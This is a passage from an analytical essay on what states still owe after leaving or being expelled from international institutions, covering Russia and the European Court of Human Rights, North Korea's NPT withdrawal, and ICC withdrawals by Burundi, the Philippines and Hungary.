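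Suppose Russian police tortured one prisoner on 1 September 2022 and another on 1 October. The Court could rule on the first case, even years later, and Russia would have to pay any compensation it awarded, but the Court could not hear the second case. The same cut-off applies to Ukrainians harmed by Russian forces, so the expulsion also ended this protection for people in the country Russia had attacked.

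Russia also remained a party to Council treaties that are open to non-members, including one that lets a committee of experts visit prisons to prevent torture. Russia decided to leave that treaty in 2025, complaining that the Council had kept it from filling its place on the committee.

### Judgments without compliance

The Court has made extensive use of its remaining power. On 9 July 2025 it ruled in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, which combined four complaints about the fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, the invasion of 2022 and the shooting down of flight MH17, a passenger jet with many Dutch people on board. The judges agreed unanimously that they could rule on events before 16 September 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia found guilty by ECHR in major Ukraine-Netherlands case*. They found a pattern of violations, including violations of the right to life and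 the ban on torture. They put off deciding on compensation and separated the MH17 claims from the rest, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Russia* (2026).

The Court is still opening cases about the six-month period. In July 2026 it notified Russia of complaints from 111 Ukrainian civilians in *Menyaylo and Others v. Russia and Lepekha and Others v. Russia* (2026). They allege that Russian soldiers held them in a school basement in the village of Yahidne for almost a month in March 2022, and that eleven people died there. The Court expects to finish the cases between the Ukrainian and Russian governments by the end of 2028, according to Ukrinform's *ECHR plans to complete Ukraine-Russia interstate cases by end of 2028*.

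Russia has ignored all of this. According to The Insider, it told the Court on 28 March 2022 that it would not comply with judgments issued after 16 March, and it has not answered the Court since. It passed laws to that effect in June 2022. The Committee of Ministers still supervises how states carry out judgments. Russia may attend those meetings to give and receive information, without a vote, but it has stayed away.

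At the end of 2025, Russia had yet to fully carry out 3,025 judgments and settlements, almost 44 percent of the total for all countries, according to the Council of Europe's *19th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers 2025*. It owed more than €3 billion in compensation (Law Society Gazette, *Pending Russia cases are 44% of ECtHR files*, 2026).

But most of this backlog predates the expulsion, since about two-thirds of the cases, 1,994 of them, had become final before 16 March 2022. By early 2019 the Committee had closed fewer than 30 percent of all Russian cases. Much of the unpaid money probably also dates from Russia's years as a member. In 2014 the Court awarded almost €2 billion to the shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had dismantled, and in 2017 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the country could not carry out the judgment. In 2022 Russia stopped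 complying even in the easy cases. Vadim Prokhorov, a lawyer who represented an opposition politician, told Meduza (*Europe’s human rights court drops 879 Russian complaints*, 2026) that in its last years as a member Russia had ignored the Court's other demands but still paid compensation.

### The Court gives up on 879 complaints

In September 2022 the Court had about 15,800 complaints against Russia that did not concern armed conflict, and it later received another 2,100. The Insider reported that the Court issued judgments on about 14,500 and rejected or struck out some 2,500. In September 2026 the Court announced that on 7 July it had struck out the last 879 without deciding whether Russia had violated anyone's rights. It will continue to examine about 5,700 complaints over armed conflicts.

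Under the Convention, the Court can drop a complaint when continuing is "no longer justified". The judges cited Russia's refusal to cooperate, the need to attend to cases from the 46 remaining members, and the many earlier rulings that already covered the main types of Russian violation. They can restore the complaints if circumstances change, for example if Russia returns to the Convention.

More than 1,500 people and organisations lost the chance to have their cases heard, including victims of bombing in Chechnya. The oldest complaint dated from 2007, 15 years before Russia's membership ended, so the Court's own slowness is partly to blame. The Russian human rights group Memorial objected in *We Are Outraged by the ECHR’s Decision to Strike Out 879 Applications* (2026) that the Convention requires the Court to continue examining a case whenever respect for human rights demands it, and that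 saving money is not a sufficient reason to stop. Memorial wants the Council to create a compensation fund and recover the money from Russian state assets abroad.

Lawyers whose clients lost their cases disagree about how much a judgment is worth if Russia won't obey it. Maxim Olenichev, who handled six of the complaints, told Meduza that a ruling documents the violation, helps a victim apply for asylum and creates a debt that accrues interest. A lawyer still working in Russia said that such rulings had never been decisive in any asylum case the lawyer had seen, and that in practice they "really don't matter". The lawyer was still deeply disappointed, because victims had at least wanted a court to declare that they were right.

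The strike-out shows a weakness in obligations that survive expulsion. Russia still had a duty to answer for its earlier acts, but that duty was of little use to these applicants once the Court stopped spending time on their cases. An expelled state pays no dues, so the other members have to fund any proceedings against it. Olenichev noted that those members could ask why their money was going to Russian cases.

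### Standards or protection

The case for keeping Russia in was that suspension had already removed it from the Committee and the Assembly, while the Convention still protected people in Russia against their government. Membership had also done some good. In the early 2000s Russia took steps in response to major rulings, including one on conditions in its overcrowded prisons, and later it usually paid victims modest sums. FATF also suspended Russia over the war but kept it as a member.

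But FATF's main concern is dirty money, and Russia was still in FATF's network of assessments. The Council exists to protect human rights and peaceful cooperation among its members, and one of them was trying to conquer another. If the Council had kept Russia, it would have had difficulty demanding better conduct from governments with lesser faults. Members had also tried leniency in 2019, and that had not improved how Russia treated its critics or Ukraine.

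By 16 March, Russia had already announced its departure, so its citizens would have lost the Convention's protection within months even without the expulsion. If the other members had stopped at suspension, Russia would probably still have left, or stayed and ignored the Court, though this is uncertain. Russia cited the loss of its rights of representation in its notice as one of its reasons for leaving, and it had earlier stayed away from the Assembly for years over a much milder sanction.

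The unpaid judgments may matter more if Russia one day wants to return, as Greece did after its dictatorship fell. Prokhorov thinks one of the first questions then should be whether Russia obeys the Convention and carries out the Court's rulings. The Committee already keeps a list of what each major judgment requires, which the members could use as conditions for readmission.

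## Leaving after a breach: North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It left by its own decision, whereas the other members of the Council of Europe expelled Russia within three weeks of its open attack on one of them. North Korea left a decade after inspectors found signs that it was hiding plutonium, and then built the weapons that the treaty forbids.

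The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and have a right to share in the technology. The treaty has no clause on suspension or expulsion, and if the other parties suspended the treaty toward a state that broke it, they would only free that state to build weapons.

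### Three months and a statement of reasons

The first paragraph of Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), allows a state to withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must describe those events.

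Article X does not appoint anyone to judge a state's reasons for leaving. It also does not stop a state from leaving while it is in breach, or require it to return the technology it acquired as a member. Lawyers usually read the treaty as allowing a state to build a uranium enrichment plant under inspection. A state could build one, stockpile the enriched uranium, give three months' notice and then turn the inspectors away, keeping both the plant and the uranium.

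The negotiators copied much of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) compare the two texts and show that the negotiators added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons. Bunn and Rhinelander explain the purpose of these additions in *NPT Withdrawal*, an article for the parties' 2005 conference. George Bunn had helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the United States. During the talks, Brazil complained that the new wording would restrict the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed, and justified the restriction by the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council can delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it.

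Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, stresses that the departing state itself decides whether its interests are in danger. It arguably has to decide in good faith, but the treaty provides no way of checking. This is compatible with the Security Council's power to stop a state from leaving, because that power comes from the UN Charter and would exist without Article X. Article X gives the Council three months' notice in which to act.

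### From the first inspections to the first test

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. It should have had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in force within about 18 months, but the agreement did not take effect until April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency's analysis soon contradicted North Korea's declaration and suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and refused again in February 1993 when the agency formally demanded a special inspection.

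On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It cited a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and the demand for inspections, which it said was based on intelligence the Americans had invented. The notice would have taken effect on 12 June, but North Korea suspended it on 11 June, during talks with the United States.

Over the following year North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. In May 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium the country had made. The IAEA cut off most technical aid on 10 June, and three days later North Korea left the agency. It was still a party to the NPT, so in the agency's view it still had to admit inspectors, but North Korea disagreed.

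Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang that month and helped start new negotiations. Under the resulting Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and plutonium plant. In return, the United States would arrange for modern power reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, and deliveries of heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was running. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but never got the access they needed to check North Korea's original declaration.

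The arrangement collapsed in late 2002. In October the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium for weapons. The oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea ended the freeze. It began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal", according to *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), issued by its state news agency, KCNA. In the same statement North Korea denied any intention of making nuclear weapons, but it tested one on 9 October 2006.

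### Had North Korea left?

North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Its UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, therefore gave 11 January 2003 as the date of its withdrawal, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003).

The weakness of this argument is that treaty law lets a state revoke a notice but has no rule for pausing one. If a state could suspend its notice a day before it took effect and resume it ten years later, the other parties would lose the warning that Article X requires. The disagreement dates back to the 1993 suspension, after which WISE, an anti-nuclear network, reported that North Korea considered itself outside the treaty, while Western governments considered it still a member.

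Kirgis agrees that North Korea broke the notice requirement but doubts that this invalidated its withdrawal. Article X is worded as a promise to give three months' notice, not as a condition for leaving. The withdrawal may therefore have taken effect after three months, or it may have taken effect at once, with any state harmed by the short notice entitled to reparation. On a third view, North Korea never validly left.

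| View of the 2003 announcement | Date of departure | Did the 2006 test break the NPT? |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect at once | 10 or 11 January 2003 | No |
| It needed a new three-month period | 10 April 2003 | No |
| It was invalid | North Korea is still a party | Yes |

The April date seems the most convincing. It keeps the three months' notice that the treaty requires without letting a procedural fault permanently bar North Korea from leaving, and North Korea did not change its mind during those months. In 2004 Germany proposed that the parties agree that a state in breach cannot withdraw, which suggests that the treaty did not already clearly prevent this. Whichever date is right, North Korea remains responsible for refusing the inspections in 1993 and expelling the inspectors in 2002, because it was still a party at both times.

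The parties have never chosen between these views. When they met in the spring of 2003, the chairman put North Korea's nameplate away instead of opening a debate on its status. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* notes that neither the parties nor the three governments that keep the treaty's records had issued a statement on when North Korea left. The UN still includes North Korea in its count of 191 parties.

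This silence probably suits the other parties, because accepting the withdrawal would mean conceding that a state can cheat, leave and keep what it gained. If they ruled that North Korea was still a party, it could claim a seat at conferences that decide by consensus, and could block them. In May 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reported that the other parties do not recognise the exit as valid, and that 86 of them joined the EU in a statement on the North Korean nuclear problem. The same month, North Korea declared that the treaty did not bind it, according to New Kerala's *North Korea Declares Itself Not Bound by NPT, Rejects UN Pressure*.

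### How the inspectors lost their rights

Article 26 of North Korea's safeguards agreement keeps the agreement in force only "as long as" North Korea is a party to the NPT. Leaving the IAEA in 1994 therefore did not end North Korea's duty to admit inspectors, but a valid withdrawal from the NPT would end it. Iran's agreement has the same standard clause.

Some older safeguards agreements cover particular equipment or material and do not depend on NPT membership. North Korea signed one in 1977 for a research reactor and a smaller test assembly. But it did not cover the reactor and plant that North Korea built later and used to produce plutonium for its weapons programme.

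Once the inspectors had gone, only the Security Council could have imposed a new duty to readmit them. In May 1993 the Council had called on North Korea to cooperate but had not required it to. Bunn and Rhinelander write that China opposed demanding that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons, though the other four permanent members and most of the elected ones seemed ready to do so.

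The Council did even less in 2003. Its president circulated North Korea's letter on 10 January and told reporters that members would consult on it the following week, according to UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003). Pak had warned that his country would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. In February the IAEA reported that North Korea was in breach and that the agency could no longer check whether nuclear material was going into weapons. China insisted on negotiations, which it hosted from April, and the Council took no decision.

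The Security Council acted only after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Resolution 1718 imposed sanctions, ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and required it to follow the rules that apply to NPT parties, including its old safeguards agreement. These duties come from the UN Charter, so North Korea cannot escape them by giving notice of withdrawal under Article X of the NPT. After a second test in 2009, the Council again demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal" and return to the treaty (UN Security Council, *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). This wording also avoided the question of whether North Korea had already left, since a government can retract an announcement in either case.

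North Korea has not obeyed the Security Council. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a new agreement but had to leave in 2009, and by 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests. The Council had made the treaty's duties legally binding on North Korea again, but only after the country had acquired nuclear weapons, which made it much harder to coerce.

### Proposals to make leaving harder

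Amending Article X is hardly realistic. An amendment needs the support of a majority of all parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep its exit open could decline to ratify. Reformers have therefore looked for changes that don't require amending the treaty.

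The Security Council unanimously adopted several of their ideas in Resolution 1887 on 24 September 2009, at a summit chaired by President Barack Obama. The full text is in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009).

The resolution affirms that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. France had argued for this in 2004, and it matches the default rule in the Vienna Convention. The affirmation removes a possible excuse but adds no penalty, and legal responsibility is unlikely to matter much to a state that has left to build a bomb.

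Other proposals concern the nuclear material and technology a state keeps when it leaves. Resolution 1887 encourages exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer leaves or breaks its safeguards agreement. It also urges them to make buyers agree that inspections of those supplies will continue after the agreement ends. Germany wanted to go further and place permanent safeguards on all equipment, technology and know-how that a state had obtained through membership.

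The advantage of such a contract is that the duty exists before any state considers leaving and does not depend on the NPT. But "encourages" and "urges" leave the decision to exporters, who compete for customers and may not want to impose unpopular terms. Reclaiming a reactor would also require the cooperation of the government that had just left. These clauses would have covered little of North Korea's programme. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that the country copied the Yongbyon reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it with uranium from its own mines. A supplier also could not have reclaimed the training that Soviet experts gave its scientists.

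Continued inspections would be more useful than the return of equipment, because they would at least show the other states what was happening. They would depend on the government admitting inspectors, but a refusal would be a new breach that the other states could see at once. That would raise p, the chance of detection, even without an inspection.

Another set of proposals would make the Security Council react automatically. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wanted every notice of withdrawal to trigger a review. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General wanted immediate checks on whether the departing state had complied with the treaty. Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities proposed that the Council declare in advance that it would be a threat to peace for a state to leave and make weapons from material or plants it had acquired as a member. The Council would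 also be ready to authorise increasingly severe measures.

Resolution 1887 contains only the mildest version of this. The Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", but it did not commit itself to inspections or penalties. An automatic review would guarantee a meeting, but any permanent member could still veto what the others proposed. Many non-aligned governments also object to the whole effort because, in their view, it takes away a sovereign right from states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament.

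The disarmament record weakens the moral case for restricting exit, but it does not make the present rule safe. The strongest proposal seems to be a supply contract with inspections that continue after a state leaves the treaty, since it needs no new vote after a breach. It works best for states that still depend on foreign suppliers.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and measures on withdrawal were an expected topic at the meeting in New York in April and May 2026. The Vienna Group of Ten, a set of mostly European governments that also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand, had proposed seven principles on withdrawal in a 2024 paper published by the United Nations. Several repeated points from Resolution 1887. The group also wanted everything a state acquired under the treaty for peaceful use to stay under safeguards after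 it left, and asked governments to try to dissuade a departing state, partly by addressing its "legitimate security needs".

The group submitted another paper on withdrawal to the conference itself, but the meeting ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had, although its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had produced four drafts. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the failure to a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

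North Korea had already left the treaty and could not obstruct the conference, but Iran was still a party and could help block the document in which the others might have agreed on how to treat a state that leaves.

### Iran in 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in 2026, although the sites were under IAEA safeguards. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the first attacks. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants. They could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The conference drafts of May 2026 still called for Iran's "full and timely cooperation".

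On 20 September 2026 Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill on leaving the NPT to the board that runs parliament's business, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Its supporters argued that membership would bring Iran "nothing but losses" (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). Nine days later the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament would consider the proposal.

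Another lawmaker, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said Iran would not leave, because higher officials had directed it to stay. According to the Egyptian news site Veto (2026), he thought Iran should wait to leave until it had a nuclear weapon. He warned that announcing a withdrawal, or even debating it in parliament, could harm Iran further.

To withdraw under Article X, Iran's government would have to send notice to every party and to the Security Council, and a bill does not do that. In mid-November the state broadcaster Press TV was still quoting a senior lawmaker who called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (*NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026), so Iran had evidently not given notice by then.

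If Iran gave notice on 1 January 2027, its duties under the treaty and its safeguards agreement would run until the end of March. Its reasons would fit Article X better than North Korea's did, since the bombing of its inspected nuclear plants plainly relates to the treaty's subject. Iran would still face some restrictions after leaving. Older Security Council resolutions that demand a halt to enrichment came back into force in September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China dispute this.

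### What a threat to leave can gain

North Korea gained a good deal from its 1993 threat to leave the NPT. Before the threat, the dispute was about whether inspectors could see two waste sites. Afterwards the United States negotiated with North Korea directly, gave it security assurances and promised it reactors and oil, while North Korea kept the two sites closed to inspectors. The timing helped North Korea, because the parties were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, and a withdrawal shortly before then would have set a bad precedent.

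The United States made the concessions partly because North Korea threatened to leave the treaty. It was also worried about the plutonium in the fuel that North Korea removed in May 1994, and about a war on the Korean peninsula. The concessions secured a freeze on plutonium production that lasted about eight years, but they showed other members that a state in breach could be rewarded for staying in the treaty.

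In the deterrence condition, a threat of this kind works by lowering q, the chance that the other members punish a breach. If they expect punishment to drive the offender out, they also expect their inspectors to lose access, and may prefer to bargain.

Iran has had much less success with threatening to leave. In 2025 its officials warned that it might leave the NPT if Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions. The three governments did so anyway, and Iran stayed. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the following year. One likely reason the threat failed is that Iran had already shut inspectors out of the sites that mattered most, so the other members had less to lose if it left. Giving notice of withdrawal would also be dangerous for Iran, because its enemies might treat it as a sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

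By staying in the treaty, Iran keeps its place at the conferences and can protest, as a party, that others bombed inspected sites. It can also still leave later. That option would give Iran more leverage in negotiations if inspectors regained access to the bombed plants and the missing uranium, because Iran could then threaten to end that access.

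## Obligations that outlast withdrawal: the International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists the obligations a state still has after it leaves, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not. The Court sits in The Hague and tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has about 125 member states but no police, so it relies on governments to arrest suspects. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, each after the Court's prosecutor had begun to look into killings there. A former Philippine president is now on trial in The Hague, but nobody from Burundi is.

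### What Article 127 preserves

Article 127 of the Statute, which the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) reproduces in full, contains four rules:

1. A state withdraws by writing to the UN Secretary-General. Its membership ends one year after he receives the notice, unless the notice gives a later date.
2. The state keeps the obligations that arose while it was a party, including unpaid dues.
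3. It must go on cooperating in criminal investigations and proceedings that began before its exit took effect, if it had a duty to cooperate in them.
4. Its exit does not affect the "continued consideration of any matter" that the Court was already considering before that date.

The rule on earlier obligations largely repeats Article 70 of the Vienna Convention. The duty to cooperate is more demanding in practice, because a former member may have to arrest someone years after leaving. The rule on matters under consideration protects the Court's power to judge and does not by itself require the state to do anything.

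Suppose a member gives notice on 1 January 2027.

| | Until the end of 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes committed on its territory | The Court can try them | The Court normally cannot try new ones |
| Proceedings | The prosecutor can open them | The Court can continue with matters it was already considering |
| Duty to cooperate | In all the Court's investigations and cases | Only in those that began before 2028 |

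If soldiers massacre villagers in March 2027 and the judges authorise an investigation that October, the state must still arrest a suspect it finds in 2031. If the massacre happens in March 2028, the Court can act only by another route, such as a referral from the UN Security Council. The hardest case is a massacre in 2027 that the prosecutor has only begun to examine when the state leaves. The Court's judges disagreed for years about a case of this kind from the Philippines.

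### Burundi: a clear duty and no cooperation

In 2015 Burundi's president, Pierre Nkurunziza, sought a third term, and his security forces killed and tortured people who opposed it. In April 2016 the ICC prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, the stage at which the prosecutor decides whether there are good enough grounds to ask the judges for a full investigation. Burundi gave notice of withdrawal that October.

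The prosecutor asked for an investigation in September 2017, under seal, and the judges authorised it on 25 October, two days before Burundi's withdrawal took effect. They held that Burundi's duty to cooperate would last through the investigation and any resulting trial, as Ochoa (2026) explains in *A Not So Clean Break*. Burundi has the clearest surviving obligation of the former members discussed here.

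Burundi's government rejected the decision and announced that it would not cooperate. By mid-2025 the Court had not made any arrest warrants in the case public. It may have issued secret ones, and investigators can interview the many Burundians who fled abroad, so the investigation has not necessarily failed. But Ochoa reports that murders, disappearances and torture continued with almost total impunity, and that a UN commission of inquiry confirmed that crimes against humanity persisted. The Court's investigation does not cover crimes committed wholly after Burundi left.

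### The Philippines: an investigation opened after exit

Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines in 2016 and began a "war on drugs". The police have reported more than 6,000 deaths during his presidency, while human rights groups put the number as high as 30,000. The prosecutor announced a preliminary examination on 8 February 2018, and the Philippines gave notice of withdrawal 37 days later. Unlike in Burundi's case, the one-year notice period ended before the prosecutor had asked for an investigation.

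| | Burundi | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination opened | April 2016 | February 2018 |
| State gave notice | October 2016 | March 2018 |
| Exit took effect | 27 October 2017 | 17 March 2019 |
| Prosecutor asked for an investigation | September 2017 | May 2021 |
| Judges authorised it | 25 October 2017 | 15 September 2021 |

The Philippine government later argued that the 2021 authorisation had come too late. In July 2023 the Appeals Chamber let the investigation continue by three votes to two, but the majority did not decide that question because it found that the government had not properly raised it. The two dissenting judges, Marc Perrin de Brichambaut and Gocha Lordkipanidze, thought the Court had lost the power to open an investigation when the Philippines left.

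Duterte's lawyers raised the point again after his arrest, and this time the Appeals Chamber answered it, on 22 April 2026. All five judges agreed that a state must normally be a member when the Court begins to exercise its jurisdiction. Article 12 of the Statute allows the Court to do so if the state where the crime happened, or the suspect's own state, "are Parties". The prosecutor suggested that the present tense might be a drafting accident, but the judges did not believe this, since Article 12 was perhaps the hardest compromise in the negotiation. The investigation could therefore go ahead only if Article 127 made an exception.

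Four of the five judges held that it did, because the preliminary examination was already a "matter under consideration" when the Philippines left. The defence objected that the French text uses the narrower word *affaires*, and that "the Court" in this clause means its judges, not its prosecutor. The majority replied that when language versions differ, under treaty law the meaning that best fits the treaty's purpose prevails, and the purpose here is to end impunity. It added that the Statute regulates preliminary examinations and makes the prosecutor's office an organ of the Court. If preliminary examinations did not count, a government could escape by giving notice of withdrawal as soon as it learned that the prosecutor was examining its conduct.

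Lordkipanidze dissented again, arguing in his *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze* (2026) that preliminary examinations are too informal to bring a matter before the Court, which happens only when judges authorise an investigation. He thinks one year is enough for the prosecutor to finish an examination and obtain the judges' permission. In his view, the majority's reading would let the Court open investigations indefinitely and make the right to leave meaningless.

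The Burundi case partly supports him, because the prosecutor met the deadline there. But she had opened that examination six months before Burundi gave notice, compared with five weeks before the Philippines did. A strict one-year limit would favour governments that give notice soon after an examination opens. The majority's rule, by contrast, sets no firm deadline for an investigation. The majority describes the result as a "clear timeline", but the only firm deadline is for opening the preliminary examination, which the prosecutor can do without asking a judge. Duterte's lawyer, Nicholas Kaufman, complained that an investigation might now begin "even twenty years down the line", GMA Network reported. The drafters could have avoided both problems by giving the prosecutor a fixed period after a state's exit to ask for an investigation.

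### Why Manila handed Duterte over

The judges issued a secret warrant for Duterte on 7 March 2025, and he was in the Court's custody five days later. The Philippines had been outside the Court for almost six years, and for most of that time its government had refused to help the Court.

Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won the presidency in 2022 with Duterte's daughter Sara as his running mate, and repeatedly said that the Court had no jurisdiction over the Philippines. The two families later fell out. In November 2024 Sara Duterte, by then vice president, said publicly that she had arranged for someone to kill Marcos if she were murdered. The House of Representatives, which Marcos's allies controlled, impeached her in February 2025, and her father was arrested five weeks later. Marcos said that his government was meeting its commitments to Interpol, the international police organisation, and did not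 present the arrest as a duty to the Court.

The Philippines may not have had such a duty. Article 127 requires cooperation in investigations that began before a state left, and this one began two and a half years afterwards. The 2026 appeal was about the Court's power to try Duterte, which is a separate question. To argue that the duty existed, the Court could cite a 2021 judgment of the Philippine Supreme Court, which Ochoa reads as affirming that the country must still accept the ICC's jurisdiction over its years of membership. Even with its duty in doubt, the Philippines handed over a former president because the government in power had a reason to help. Burundi's government had no such reason and did nothing, although its duty was much clearer.

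Philippine law made the surrender easier. Republic Act 9851, passed in 2009, allows the authorities to hand a suspect to an international court that is already dealing with the case, and leaving the Rome Statute did not repeal it. But the act uses the word "may", so it does not compel an unwilling government to surrender anyone.

Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026. He faces three counts of crimes against humanity covering 84 murders and two attempted murders, some of them from his time as mayor of Davao City, and he denies the charges. Prosecutors plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses, and the trial should last months, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026). Duterte is 81. His lawyers argued that he was too frail to take part, but in September the judges found him fit to stand trial, relying on the unanimous view of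 a panel of experts, according to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026).

The Court also wants Senator Ronald dela Rosa, who was Duterte's national police chief. Philippine officials offered a reward for his capture in October 2026. *Curious case of Bato* (Chico 2026) puts the reward at 50 million pesos. Kristina Conti, a lawyer for the victims, said his case could not proceed until he was surrendered to the Court (Oliquino 2026, *ICC Case Against Senator Bato Dela Rosa Stalled Until Surrender*).

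Philippine courts have not settled the domestic law either. In November the Supreme Court voted nine to four to dismiss petitions against Duterte's arrest and transfer as moot. Antonio Kho Jr., who dissented, warned that the dismissal could leave constitutional questions open in dela Rosa's case (Murcia, 2026, *SC's Du30 ruling raises questions*).

### Hungary and the notices that states took back

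In November 2024 the Court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. As a member, Hungary had a duty to arrest him, but in April 2025 Viktor Orbán welcomed him to Budapest and the Hungarian government announced that it was leaving the Court. The UN received Hungary's notice on 2 June 2025, so the exit would have taken effect on 2 June 2026.

In July 2025 the Court's judges found that Hungary had broken its duty to cooperate and referred the matter to the assembly of member states. The Statute lets members take away a state's vote for unpaid dues, but it does not provide for suspending or fining a member that refuses to make an arrest. Mongolia, also a member, received Vladimir Putin in September 2024 despite a warrant for his arrest, and the judges could again only refer the case to the assembly. A government that ignores the Court while it is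 a member is unlikely to obey it after leaving.

After Orbán lost the April 2026 election, the new parliament cancelled the withdrawal in late May, days before it was due to take effect. Article 127 does not mention taking back a notice, so the Vienna Convention's default rule allowed the cancellation. Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary's Recommitment to ICC* (2026) welcomed the reversal as a chance for the EU to support international justice more widely.

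Hungarian press coverage, such as Sereg's *Netanjahut és Putyint is letartóztathatják hazánkban* (2026), emphasised that Netanyahu and Putin could now be arrested in Hungary. Under the wording of Article 127, Hungary would have had to arrest them even after leaving, because both cases began while it was a member. Leaving would therefore not have legally freed Orbán to invite either man again, but it would have freed Hungary from cooperating in later cases and made it politically easier to refuse in the existing ones.

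Two African states had also revoked their withdrawal notices before they took effect. Gambia gave notice in November 2016 under its long-time ruler Yahya Jammeh, who lost an election the following month. His successor, Adama Barrow, revoked it in February 2017. South Africa gave notice in October 2016, after a dispute over its failure to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he visited in 2015. A court in Pretoria ruled that the government should have asked parliament first, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017. Because South Africa was still a member in 2023, it would have been obliged to arrest Putin if he had attended that year's BRICS summit in Johannesburg, so he stayed away.

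Voters in Gambia and Hungary replaced the government during the notice year, and a domestic court intervened in South Africa, so none of these three reversals came from pressure by other members alone. A shorter notice period would have removed the chance to reverse the decision before it took effect. With six months' notice, for example, Hungary would have left in December 2025, and Magyar's government would have had to rejoin.

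### New departures

On 22 September 2025 the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced that they were leaving the ICC immediately, as they had done with ECOWAS the year before. They called the Court a tool of neocolonial repression. Under Article 127, a state remains a member for at least a year after the UN receives its written notice of withdrawal. The announcement therefore did not end their membership, and the earliest they could have left was September 2026.

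Article 127 would affect the three countries differently. The Court has been investigating crimes in Mali since 2013, at the request of an earlier Malian government, so Mali would still have to cooperate in that investigation after leaving. The prosecutor had not announced any examination of Burkina Faso or Niger when they declared their exit. If none was announced before they left, the 2026 ruling suggests that the Court could not normally open a case later, even over killings committed while they were members.

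Venezuela followed in July 2026, accusing the Court of "geographical bias", according to Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból* (2026). The prosecutor has had an investigation open there since 2021, so leaving would not end Venezuela's duty to cooperate in it.

### Answering for the past and refraining in future

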